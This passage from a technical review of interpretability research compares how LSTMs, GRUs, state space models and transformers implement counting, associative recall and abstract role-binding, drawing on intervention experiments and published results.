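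The recurrent architecture requires the network to carry some information forward, but doesn't determine what form that information takes. LSTMs and GRUs are both recurrent, but only the LSTMs kept a clean count on the same-object task.

Earlier work had already found a difference between these two designs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared how they update their memory. An LSTM has a memory cell $c$ with the update

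$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t,$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. If both gates are 1 and the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ is +1 or −1, the cell counts up or down, with no upper limit built into the formula. A GRU uses a single gate $z_t$ for both parts:

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t.$$

A GRU updates each neuron's state to a weighted average of the old state and a new value between −1 and 1, so no neuron can leave that range. With finite precision, a GRU neuron therefore cannot count without limit.

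Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with 10 neurons, to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to $n = 256$. Beyond that, small errors in its counting steps added up, for example when it counted up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. The GRU made mistakes within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once $n$ exceeded 38. On random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

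Plots of the LSTM's activity showed individual neurons rising and falling with the count. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide. As described earlier, two neurons in Grant and colleagues' LSTM also followed the count, but swapping them usually failed. The GRU's limited range does not prevent it from counting to 20, because it can take small steps within that range or combine many neurons. The multi-object results confirm that it can learn to count that high.

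The size of a GRU's state also affected how closely it matched the up-down program. GRUs of many sizes could solve the multi-object task, but those with larger states tended to align better with a single count. Grant and colleagues suggest that with more dimensions, the count and the phase are more likely to occupy perpendicular directions, which a rotation can separate. During training, alignment rose at about the same time as accuracy and changed little afterwards. An earlier workshop paper, *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks That Count* (Grant et al., 2024), reported that the representations can continue to vary after a network consistently solves the task.

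### Recomputation in the transformers

In a two-layer transformer, a running count that one position passes to the next must be in the state between the two layers. A position has no information from other positions before the first attention layer, and it can't pass any on after the second.

Grant and colleagues replaced a response token's whole state at this point with the state of a response token from another sequence. If the state held the running count, the network should have continued like the other sequence. In 96.4% of cases, however, the transformers with rotary encodings continued as they would have without the swap. The figure was 94.9% for those trained on the variable-length version. A DAS search for the up-down count reached only 0.127, and 0.111 in the transformers without position encodings.

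These results rule out a count that passes from one response token to the next. They leave open a mixed solution, in which the first layer adds up the D's at the trigger and later positions read the total from there. Swapping the state of a response token would not change a total stored at the trigger. Such a network would store a number but not update it with each response.

To test the summing program, the researchers used DAS to look for the value each token contributes in its embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first attention layer. Replacing the +1 of a D with the −1 of an R should lower the sum by two and make the network produce two fewer responses. The interventions had this result in 80.0% of trials in the transformers with rotary encodings, and in 93.5% in the networks trained on the variable-length version, where the count can't be inferred from position.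 The lower figure suggests that the other transformers relied partly on position.

These percentages are easier to reach than the same percentages for a count, because the researchers sampled tokens equally from both phases. About half of the swaps therefore exchanged two D's or two R's and should have changed nothing. An accuracy of 80.0% could still include many failures among the swaps that should have had an effect.

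*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) fitted a rotation to each of two networks so that part of one network's state could replace part of the other's. GRUs trained from different starting weights could use each other's states on the multi-object task. Transfer between a GRU and a transformer mostly failed, although their states were fairly similar by two common correlation-based measures. Most comparisons used only two networks of each type, but the result agrees with the earlier interventions.

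### Why a running count needs many layers

The proof by Grant and colleagues that a transformer can update a carried variable at most once per attention layer works as follows. Let $s_i$ be the running state after token $x_i$, computed from the previous state by some rule $g$:

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i).$$

Before the first attention layer, only position 0 holds its running state, $s_0$. In the first layer, position 1 can read $s_0$ and compute $s_1$. Computing $s_2$ requires $s_1$, but a layer updates all positions at the same time from the output of the layer below, where position 1 does not yet hold $s_1$. So position 2 cannot compute $s_2$ until the second layer, position 3 cannot compute $s_3$ until the third, and so on. After $\ell$ layers, only positions 0 through $\ell$ can hold their running states.

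A sequence with 20 items changes the count 40 times, 20 times up and 20 times down. A transformer that updated a running count at each of these changes would need at least 40 layers, but the ones in the study had two.

The proof assumes that the network can obtain each state only from the one before it. The single-layer parity solution of Liu and colleagues shows that counting does not require this. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about running counters in general. A transformer position can therefore hold the correct count, as long as it did not get that count by updating the one at the previous position.

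Grant and colleagues worked out how one attention layer can do this in a simplified version of the task, with one kind of D and no start or trigger token. Without position encodings, how strongly a response token attends to another token depends only on whether that token is a D or an R. Call these strengths $s_D$ and $s_R$, and the corresponding value vectors $v_D$ and $v_R$. After $n$ D's and $m$ R's, the layer returns

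$$\frac{n\,s_D v_D + m\,s_R v_R}{n\,s_D + m\,s_R}.$$

In the simplest case, the strengths are equal and the values are +1 and −1, so the result is $(n-m)/(n+m)$. For the sequence D D R R, this is 1/3 after the first R and 0 after the second. Dividing by the number of tokens shrinks the result but never changes its sign, so zero always marks the end.

The researchers then trained a one-layer transformer on this version and edited the attention sum directly. Adding an extra R's contribution to the numerator and denominator should make the network stop one response earlier, and adding an extra D's contribution should make it stop one response later. The edits moved the end of the sequence as predicted in every trial.

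### Errors that grow with the number

In the GRUs, the accuracy of swaps fell fairly smoothly as the counts got larger and as the old and new counts got further apart. A computer program, by contrast, can overwrite a count of 17 as reliably as a count of 3. Grant and colleagues call the GRUs' variables *graded* because they behave partly like points on a continuous scale, even though the task uses only whole numbers.

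The amount of training could explain part of this. A network that counts to 15 also passes through every smaller number, so it gets more practice with small numbers. The swaps used to fit the rotation contained more small counts for the same reason, so some of the errors may come from the measurement rather than the network. The researchers did not separate these explanations.

Representing counts on a continuous scale may help a network generalize to larger counts. *Generalization in counting recurrent neural networks arises from emergent number-line representations* describes recurrent networks that were trained on counts up to 5 and then solved problems with counts up to 9. These networks received their own running total as an input at each step, and their states drifted continuously along a number line.

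Large counts are also harder to tell apart in transformers, although the reason may be different. Shaffy and colleagues studied a single attention layer that has to report how often a token occurs. If the input consists only of $n$ copies of that token and a final marker, the layer's output lies on a line between two points, at the fraction

$$\frac{n}{n+\gamma}$$

of the way along it. Here $\gamma$ is the attention weight on the marker relative to one copy of the token. If $\gamma$ is 10, the counts 1 and 2 are 0.076 apart, while 19 and 20 are only 0.011 apart. A larger $\gamma$ spaces the counts more evenly, but brings them all closer together, so the output stage needs larger weights to distinguish them. The task of Grant and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty, because the network only has to detect whether the difference is zero.

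Shaffy and colleagues found similar crowding in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. In its final layer, neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were on average less than half as far apart as those between 1 and 10. The best linear probe identified 76.5% of the counts from 1 to 10 exactly, and 62.3% of those from 91 to 100. The formula for a single layer does not explain this result, because all the prompts had the same length, and the simple model can space counts evenly when length is fixed. Still, the crowding shows that errors that grow with the count are not evidence of a carried variable.

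### Are the recurrent solutions more symbolic?

The summing program is rule-like too, as explained earlier, although Grant and colleagues call it "Context Distributed". Its variable is also abstract, since all three kinds of D have the same value. These results therefore don't imply that the recurrent networks are symbolic and the transformers are distributed.

The interventions also don't support calling all the recurrent networks symbolic. Using a rotation, the researchers could control a token's value in a transformer in 93.5% of trials, but could control the count in a same-object GRU in only 37.0%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because swapping token values often requires no change. Still, the low success rate for the GRU makes it a poor example of a symbolic solution, even though it is recurrent.

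What separates the two designs in this experiment is that the recurrent networks have a carried variable, while the transformers use recomputation.

Networks that carry information forward can also differ in how they do it. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained ten networks to repeat a string of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. Five were simple recurrent networks with a tanh update, and five were state space models with a linear update.

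In the tanh networks, states with the same number of steps left were close together, regardless of how many copies the instruction requested. Dräger fitted a transformation that changed a state into one with one fewer copy left to produce. When applied to new sequences, it made the networks stop one copy early, and the whole output was correct in 94.4% of cases. Because all strings had the same length, the experiment does not show whether the networks count the remaining steps or separately track the copies and the position within each copy.

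The state space models stored the stopping time differently. Their state consists of 64 pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates by a fixed angle at every step, like the hand of a clock. While the network is copying, the pairs' contributions to the end token largely cancel out. Near the right moment, the contributions line up and the network stops. Dräger rotated the part of each pair that depends on the number of copies by a different random angle. The networks then stopped at the right time in only 1.5% to 4.7% of cases, although they still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly.

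Adding a multiple of one fixed direction to the state nevertheless controls when these models stop. This intervention could set the number of copies to any value from one to five, even though the networks had never produced five copies in training. For the four values that required a change, the whole output was correct in 91.1% to 97.4% of cases. A state space model can therefore have a controllable stopping time without anything resembling a step-by-step countdown.

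### How far the contrast extends

Grant and colleagues tested small networks on quantities up to 20 and close variants of one task. They also compared recurrent networks only with shallow transformers. Depth is the deciding factor in their theorem, since a transformer with 40 or more layers could in principle carry the count through the longest sequences. They did not test one, so their study cannot show whether a deep transformer would learn to carry the count or recompute it.

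The quantities held out of training all fell between others that the networks had seen. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, instead trained networks on counts up to 50 and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. In some versions, the output sequence could start above 1, so the networks saw all the number words in training without seeing more than 50 items. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs succeeded on all the tasks. Transformers with one or two layers struggled. Some with four layers succeeded, but different forms of counting needed different position encodings.

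Newer recurrent designs, including state space models, did worse than older ones, even though they also pass a state from step to step. Passing a state forward is therefore not enough to make a network count beyond its training range. Chang and Bisk mostly report the best of five runs, so their results are better evidence of what each design can achieve than of what it usually learns.

As with parity, a transformer can carry a count outside its layers by writing it down. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports an experiment with a four-layer transformer that counted how often a character occurred. A simple classifier could read the final count from the network's internal state with 99% accuracy when the network first wrote out each occurrence, but with only 24% accuracy when it answered directly.

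Much larger transformers do seem to build up a count internally. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six models with 20 to 120 billion weights. A linear probe could recover the running count from the last token of the prompt at every depth tested, although less accurately for large counts in the last layer. Interventions worked in only some of the models. In those, information about the count accumulated across the positions of the items, and the middle layers moved it from there to the last token. This differs from computing the total from the individual items each time it is needed. It could still be a form of parallel summing, because a count can grow from item to item without each value being computed from the previous one.

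## Recalling pairs from context

Counting requires a network to keep track of one number. In *associative recall*, it has to keep many pairs of symbols apart and find the right one later. The input lists several keys, each followed by its value, and then repeats one of the keys. After the sequence

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the correct answer is 3, the value that followed C earlier. The pairs change with every sequence, so the network has to find the answer in its input and cannot rely on pairs it memorised in training.

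In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used this task to compare the mechanisms of seven architectures. Each sequence had 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, and no symbol could be both a key and a value. They trained two-layer networks on about 100,000 sequences and varied the width, which is how many numbers represent each token, from 16 to 256. At each width, they tried a range of learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the best network.

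The seven architectures included a transformer (called "Attention" below), Mamba and DeltaNet. A fourth, Based, alternates short convolutions with linear attention. The convolutions mix each token with the few before it, and the linear attention sums keys and values into a fixed-size state. H3, Hyena and BaseConv are earlier designs that use state space layers or convolutions instead of attention.

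### Where a network links a key to its value

A transformer can solve the task by *induction*, which takes two layers. In the first layer, each value's position attends to the position before it and copies the key, so the position of the 3 holds a record that C came just before. In the second layer, the final C attends to the position with that record and copies the 3. In *direct retrieval*, a single layer brings the answer to the final position, and the value's position holds no record of the key between the layers.

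To find out which mechanism a network used, Arora and colleagues replaced the relevant key in the list, so that "A 2 C 3" might become "A 2 K 3". The final C then has no match, so the network can't look up the answer. They then used interchange interventions to restore the original activity between the two layers at a single position. If restoring the value's position brings back the right answer, the first layer must have copied the key there, which indicates induction. If restoring the final position does, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. If restoring the key's position does, the second layer retrieves the answer.

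The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each network of width 256 assigned to the correct answer. Picking one of the 32 listed values at random would give 3.1%.

| Network | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
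| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The transformer and Based used induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena appeared to use direct retrieval in the first layer. Based reached its best score, 98.9%, at width 128. H3 failed at every width, scoring at most 1.8%.

Tests on single-layer networks confirmed the difference. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba answered 96.25% of the test questions correctly, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version. The transformer and Based, which had used both layers, failed with only one.

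### The convolution inside Mamba's layer

An intervention between layers cannot show what happens within a layer, and a Mamba layer has two parts that move information between positions. The state space part carries information over long distances. Before it comes a short convolution, which by default combines four tokens:

$$\hat{x}_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_{t-1} + w_2 x_{t-2} + w_3 x_{t-3}.$$

The weights $w$ are learned, and they are the same at every position and for every input.

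Arora and colleagues trained Mamba with shorter convolutions and with none. Networks whose convolution covered at least two tokens learned the task. Networks with no convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, scored near zero.

The researchers then repeated the restoration test inside the layers, on the output of the convolution. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved information about each key to the position of the next key. In "C 3 F 9", for example, information about C was at F. The convolution's window at F covers both C and 3, so the layer can store the two together from there. The tenth network, which had a width of 32, linked the key and value at the value's position in its second layer.

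Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba, like the transformer, performs induction. Mamba's convolution links the key to its value, and its state space part retrieves the value later. The transformer uses one attention layer for each of these two stages.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how the storage and retrieval can operate. They studied a simplified Mamba layer without gates or nonlinear functions, whose convolution covers two tokens. At each step, the convolution supplies the vectors of the current token $x_t$ and the previous token $x_{t-1}$. The layer adds their product to its state:

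$$S_t = S_{t-1} + x_t\,x_{t-1}^\top.$$

To look up a query $q$, it multiplies the state by the query's vector:

$$S_t\,q = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau\,(x_{\tau-1}\cdot q).$$

Suppose the token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Then $x_{\tau-1}\cdot q$ is 1 where the previous token matches the query and 0 everywhere else. For the query C, only the vector for 3 remains. The state also stores useless pairs, such as 2 followed by C, but the query C does not retrieve them.

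A layer of realistic size has too few dimensions for thousands of vectors to all be perpendicular, so the other pairs add some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues show that reliable recall needs a state whose size grows in proportion to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They prove that no model with a fixed-size state can do fundamentally better. The weights of their trained linear networks had almost exactly the predicted structure, and recall failed completely when they removed the convolution.

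In this circuit, the link between a key and its value forms at the value's position. A two-token window at the next key would not reach the earlier key, so the width of the convolution limits where the link can form, even when the same component makes it.

### A task in which key and value can be far apart

A convolution with a short window suits associative recall because each value comes right after its key. In ordinary language, related words can be further apart. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork", from which a reader can tell who ate the chicken. The name and the food would be further apart if John "decided to have" chicken.

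They designed a second task, *Associative Treecall*, to include such variation. A random grammar generates each sequence as a tree. Each rule produces up to five symbols, and the last one is the parent of the others. The network receives the whole sequence, then one symbol from it, and has to name that symbol's parent. The distance from child to parent varies because each child can itself expand into a longer string.

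Most architectures used the same mechanism as before. The transformer and Based used induction, as did BaseConv, which could now do the task. Mamba appeared to use direct retrieval and scored at least as high as every other architecture at every width.

Without its convolution, Mamba had learned nothing on associative recall, but on the tree task it reached 93.4% at width 256, slightly more than Based's 92.2%. Restoring the value's position, here the parent's, now brought back most of the lost performance. Mamba without the convolution had learned induction across two layers, as the transformer does.

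Mamba can therefore learn different mechanisms depending on whether it has a convolution and which task it is trained on. The experiment does not show why Mamba can do without the convolution on the tree task. The distance between key and value varies in that task, but it also has only 20 symbols instead of 8,192, and training lasted twice as long.

Some pairs are also more likely than others under the grammar, so a network can partly memorise them. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs out of training, the transformer scored 95.62% on familiar pairs and 68.12% on new ones. The networks used largely the same mechanisms for familiar and new pairs, except that BaseConv relied much less on induction for the new ones.

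### Whether recall needs a convolution

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found that Mamba can learn associative recall without a convolution. They trained models more than 3,000 times on a recall task with several queries per sequence. Transformers learned the task across a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range that a coarse search can miss. With a well-chosen learning rate, a one-layer Mamba reached 99% accuracy with its convolution and 98% without it.

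This weakens the claim that recall in Mamba depends on the convolution. Arora and colleagues had also tried learning rates over a thousandfold range, so a coarse search may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown this. Okpekpe and Orvieto did not intervene on their networks, so it is unclear how Mamba links keys and values without the convolution.

A one-layer transformer scored 2% without a convolution and 99% with one before its attention. Applying the convolution only to the attention keys, or only to the values, was enough. One attention layer can therefore do the retrieval if another component has already linked the items in each pair.

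Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured the effect of individual components more directly. They trained one-layer networks with a state of 1,024 numbers to recall 32 pairs, and switched one component on or off at a time. In RWKV-7, another linear recurrent model, they tested a removal term, which erases what the state holds for a key before the layer writes something new. The scores are averages over at least ten runs, and guessing one of the listed values would score about 0.07.

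| Component | Network | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Convolution | Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| Removal term | RWKV-7, no convolution | 0.390 | 0.653 |
| Removal term | RWKV-7, with convolution | 0.958 | 0.992 |

The convolution had the largest effect in these experiments, although it does not enlarge the recurrent state. The removal term mattered much less once the network had a convolution. Comparing a recurrent network without a convolution to a standard Mamba, which has one, can therefore mislead readers about the recurrent parts.

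These runs all used the same learning rate. When Boesch and Wee chose the best of three rates for each network, gated DeltaNet scored 0.870 without a convolution and 0.999 with one. Mamba-2 without a convolution never exceeded 0.172. Tuning recovered most of the performance lost by removing the convolution from gated DeltaNet, but not from Mamba-2. The Mamba-2 result is less certain because the researchers' own version of the model performed worse than the official one, which scored 0.867 at the original learning rate.

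A network can also look back one token without a separate convolution. Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, studied this in Mamba-3, whose state update combines the current token, with weight $\lambda$, and the previous token, with weight $1-\lambda$. They trained language models with 187 million weights. In the early layers, units with a short memory passed on mainly the previous token, which requires keeping the current one out of their output. The current token's direct contribution to that output is proportional to

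$$\lambda\,(B_t\cdot C_t),$$

where the vector $B_t$ writes the token into the state and $C_t$ reads the state out.

When $\lambda$ was trainable, these units learned a value close to zero. When the researchers fixed $\lambda$ at 1/2, the units instead learned to make $B_t$ and $C_t$ nearly perpendicular, which also brings the product close to zero. The models performed almost equally well. The units learned to pass on the previous token in both cases, and the fixed part of the design determined how they did it.

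### Limits of memory and failures of training

As with copying, a network with a fixed-size state may fail at recall well before the state is full. Boesch and Wee tested two-layer networks on only four pairs, with irrelevant tokens between the pairs and the query. Transformers answered every query correctly. Three recurrent designs, including gated DeltaNet with a convolution, stayed at chance (about 2%) in all 45 runs, even on the shortest sequences, which had 64 tokens.

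Lack of capacity cannot explain this, since a one-layer gated DeltaNet with a convolution had recalled nearly all of 32 pairs with a state of 1,024 numbers. When the number of pairs increased in that earlier test, the weaker networks lost accuracy gradually, as one would expect near a memory limit. Boesch and Wee instead blame interference, in which irrelevant tokens overwrite the stored pairs, and a weak training signal, since a single answer at the end of each sequence provides little information about which tokens to store.

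They tested this explanation by changing only the training. In their curriculum, the distance between the pairs and the query varied at random from zero to the maximum, while the test always used the maximum. An architecture that had scored 2.1% could now reach 100%.

Results still varied a lot between runs. If a score above 80% counts as success, 7 of 10 runs succeeded with the curriculum. Only 1 of 10 succeeded without it, even though the runs without it had four answers per sequence to learn from. These networks read the sequence in both directions. A version that read only forwards, with both the curriculum and the extra answers, succeeded in 5 of 10 runs.

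Longer sequences needed a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, random distances failed in all nine runs, but gradually increasing the distance worked in four of five runs. At 512 tokens, increasing it on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, while increasing it only when the network was answering well enough succeeded in all six.

Training can also reveal unused capacity in larger layers. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that linear attention models with 8,192 symbols could recall about one pair for every 32 numbers in their state. Changing the number of weights without changing the size of the state made little difference. They then took a single DeltaNet layer, with a state as large as that of a layer in their language models, and trained it on a gradually increasing number of pairs. It recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

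After ordinary training, however, a DeltaNet language model with about 340 million weights made little use of such capacity. When asked to reproduce a passage of 4,096 tokens, it predicted about half of them correctly, hardly more than it did without having seen the passage. Training it to copy raised its accuracy to 99.8% but made it much worse at predicting text it had not already seen.

Whether transformers learn recall can also depend on how they are trained. In one experiment in *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), transformers that started training with four pairs failed to learn recall within 100,000 steps, so the researchers used a curriculum that increased the number of pairs.

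Architectures still differ in recall when there are many pairs. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with equal numbers of weights. Standard attention recalled every pair in sets of up to 512. Linear attention, whose state can keep about 264 pairs apart by the researchers' estimate, scored 34% at 512 pairs. A state space model with the same state size was at chance beyond 32 pairs. That failure may come partly from training, because a memory limit alone would normally cause a more gradual decline.

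The 2026 results give training a larger role in explaining why fixed-state networks fail at recall. They provide less evidence about which mechanism a successful network uses. Boesch and Wee checked that their networks used the pairs by changing which value went with which key, but they did not test where a network links each key to its value. It is therefore unknown whether the curriculum leads to a different mechanism or only makes the usual one easier to learn.

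The architecture still mattered with the curriculum. In a harder version of the test, the irrelevant section repeated the original keys with different values, and the network had to give the first value. With the same gradually lengthening curriculum, gated DeltaNet succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with a convolution and in none of 10 without one.

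## Training data as the main cause

In the recall experiments, a better training curriculum could make a failing network succeed, but architecture still affected the results. Li and Webb go further and conclude that the diversity of the training data is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms in neural networks, and that no particular architecture is necessary.

### Abstract roles in a language model

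Their work builds on *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a study of Llama3-70B, a transformer language model with 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, made from random English tokens, and an unfinished third. For example, the correct continuation of "cat dog cat, sun car sun, pen cup" is "pen". The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

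Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* turn tokens into roles. At the third token of "cat dog cat", such a head attends to the first "cat" and passes on that token's position in the example instead of its identity, which marks the third token as having role A. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* collect these roles from the finished examples and predict that the next token has role A. In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token with role A in the unfinished example and copy it.

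To test this account, Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same token has different roles. Both "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" end in "cat", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they moved the output of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other, the model's output shifted towards the other rule's answer. Switching off the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When they started with the weakest heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to have the same effect. The outputs of the first two groups of heads also carried some information about the particular tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

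A study of one finished model cannot show what produced these heads. Yang and colleagues mention two features of transformers that might have helped produce them. Attention compares tokens directly by multiplying queries with keys, and it keeps the vectors that locate information separate from the vectors that carry it.

### Swapping a role

Li and Webb trained transformers from scratch on a shorter version of the task. The networks had 12 layers and about 86 million weights, like the language model GPT-2 Small. Each prompt contains one example and two further tokens. For "cat dog cat sun car" the correct answer is "sun", and for "cat dog dog sun car" it is "car". Every prompt has four different random tokens, and the two rules are equally common, so the network can't infer the rule from any single token and has to detect which earlier token the third one repeats.

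Let $z_\ell$ be the activity after layer $\ell$ at the third token, which is an A under one rule and a B under the other. Li and Webb averaged $z_\ell$ over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector $\hat e_{A,\ell}$, and over 1,000 ABB prompts with the same tokens to get $\hat e_{B,\ell}$. Because the tokens are the same, the difference between the averages reflects only the rule. To change the role in an ABA prompt, they replaced the activity at every layer with

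$$z_\ell - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell},$$

and they did the reverse in ABB prompts. If the network marks roles in the same way for all tokens, it should now answer "car" to the first prompt, although its input has not changed. The researchers counted how often this happened:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{test prompts on which the network gives the other rule's answer}}{\text{all test prompts}}.$$

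If an intervention only erased the rule, the network might guess between "sun" and "car", giving a flip rate of about 50%. A rate near 100% is therefore good evidence that the network uses an abstract role, but rates in the middle are hard to interpret.

With varied training data, three heads in an early layer behaved like the symbol abstraction heads of Llama3-70B, but the networks applied the rule differently. At the last position, they represented the two candidate answers in separate directions of activity. Later layers rotated these directions when the rule required it, so that the output stage read the right token.

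### The effect of diversity

Li and Webb varied the data in four ways. For these experiments, they report the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

| What varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | Most diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
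| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens with only one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The number of prompts is the least informative of these, because networks with few training prompts also failed on new ones. The vocabulary results are more informative, because with 100 tokens and two rules, the networks solved new prompts but had a flip rate of only 5%.

Adding rules at this vocabulary size raised the flip rate to 95%. The ten rules were also longer, with patterns of five symbols such as ABABA and ABCBA, so the experiment does not separate the effects of rule count and rule length.

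Tokens with only one role create the shortcut described earlier, because the third token is then enough to identify the rule. As the share of single-role tokens rose, the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, while accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum.

Li and Webb tested networks by reversing the roles that tokens had in training. Networks trained on 100 tokens, all with fixed roles, failed. Networks with a large vocabulary succeeded, even when every token had a fixed role in training. A likely reason is that learning the role of each of thousands of tokens is harder than learning to compare tokens.

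Two of the flip rates are difficult to reconcile. In the fixed-role experiment, the flip rate was 98% when no roles were fixed, and the training curves come from networks with 100 tokens. With the same two rules and 100 tokens, the vocabulary experiment had a flip rate of 5%. The fixed-role experiment used 5 million training prompts, while the vocabulary experiment used 2 million. The researchers may also have measured the two rates at different stages of training, which matters a great deal when the vocabulary is small.

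With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued long after accuracy had levelled off. This resembles *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Here, though, the networks could already generalise, and the late change was in how they did it. With 50 tokens, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise as accuracy did.

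A smaller network did not show this delay. Li and Webb trained a two-layer transformer with about half a million weights on the 50-token task. When it reached 95% accuracy, its flip rate was already 96%, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network. They suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learns first. Both networks had the same training data, so the size of the network, which is part of its architecture, affected which solution it learned first.

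It is also unclear what that first solution is. Li and Webb describe it as based on the statistics of single tokens, but when every token can fill either role, those statistics do not predict the rule, so even these networks must use the match between the third token and an earlier one. They might mark the role differently for each token, which would not be a symbolic solution. They might also compare the tokens at the last position, in which case changing the third token's activity need not have the predicted effect. A low flip rate therefore shows only that the network does not rely on an abstract role at the third token.

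### Modified transformers and MLPs

Li and Webb tested the influence of architecture by removing one feature of the transformer at a time. One variant had separate MLP weights for each position instead of sharing them across positions. Another used a single matrix to compute queries, keys and values. Both had a flip rate of 100%, as did the standard transformer. A third variant replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with a small learned network that scores each pair. Its flip rate averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.

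A plain MLP with four blocks and about 17 million weights reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Its accuracy took about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. The training data affected both models similarly. The MLP's flip rate fell as more tokens had fixed roles, and with 100 tokens and many fixed roles, it did badly when the roles were reversed.

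A second task, a small version of the recall task with two pairs in each sequence, gave similar results. The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens, but an equivalent in words would be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the network has to answer "tall". A network can solve this with *binding IDs*, which are abstract labels that an entity shares with its attribute. "Alice" and "friendly" get one label, and "Bob" and "tall" get another. When "Bob" appears again, the network retrieves its label and then finds the attribute with the same label, "tall".

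Li and Webb averaged the activity at the query, separately for queries about the first pair and queries about the second, and then swapped the two averages. They counted a flip when the network gave the other entity's attribute. The flip rate reached 100% in both the transformer and an MLP with eight blocks. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and near 100% with every larger vocabulary. When every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute, the rate fell to 44%, which is close to what guessing between the two attributes would produce.

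### Problems with the comparison

Li and Webb tested the modified transformers only with 10,000 tokens and 5 million training prompts, where the standard transformer already scores 100%. If the missing features help a network learn from less varied data, the difference would appear at 50 or 100 tokens, or with fewer prompts. They also measured these flip rates only at the end of training, so a variant that developed the mechanism late would look the same as one that developed it early. The experiment shows that none of the three features is necessary when data are plentiful, but they might still help a network learn from less data or learn sooner.

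In a transformer, the intervention changes the activity at one position, and the rest of the network computes the consequences. The plain MLP has no separate positions, so Li and Webb added the difference between the averages to the entire hidden vector in every block. This could control a late switch that selects the first or second candidate answer after the network has determined the rule. A flip rate of 100% therefore shows that the MLP has a rule signal that works for all tokens, but not that it marks the role of the third token, as the transformer does.

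Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the MLP implements its solution. Different circuits could produce equal flip rates, and whether they count as the same mechanism depends on how closely their steps have to match.

The transformers also reproduced only the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues found, not the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but have not tested this. Their results therefore concern how a network infers a rule more than how a large language model applies it.

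### Shared embeddings and unseen symbols

Like the transformer, the plain MLP still looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs. It adds information about position afterwards. The table may be important here, since a dispute about MLPs shows how much such a table can matter.

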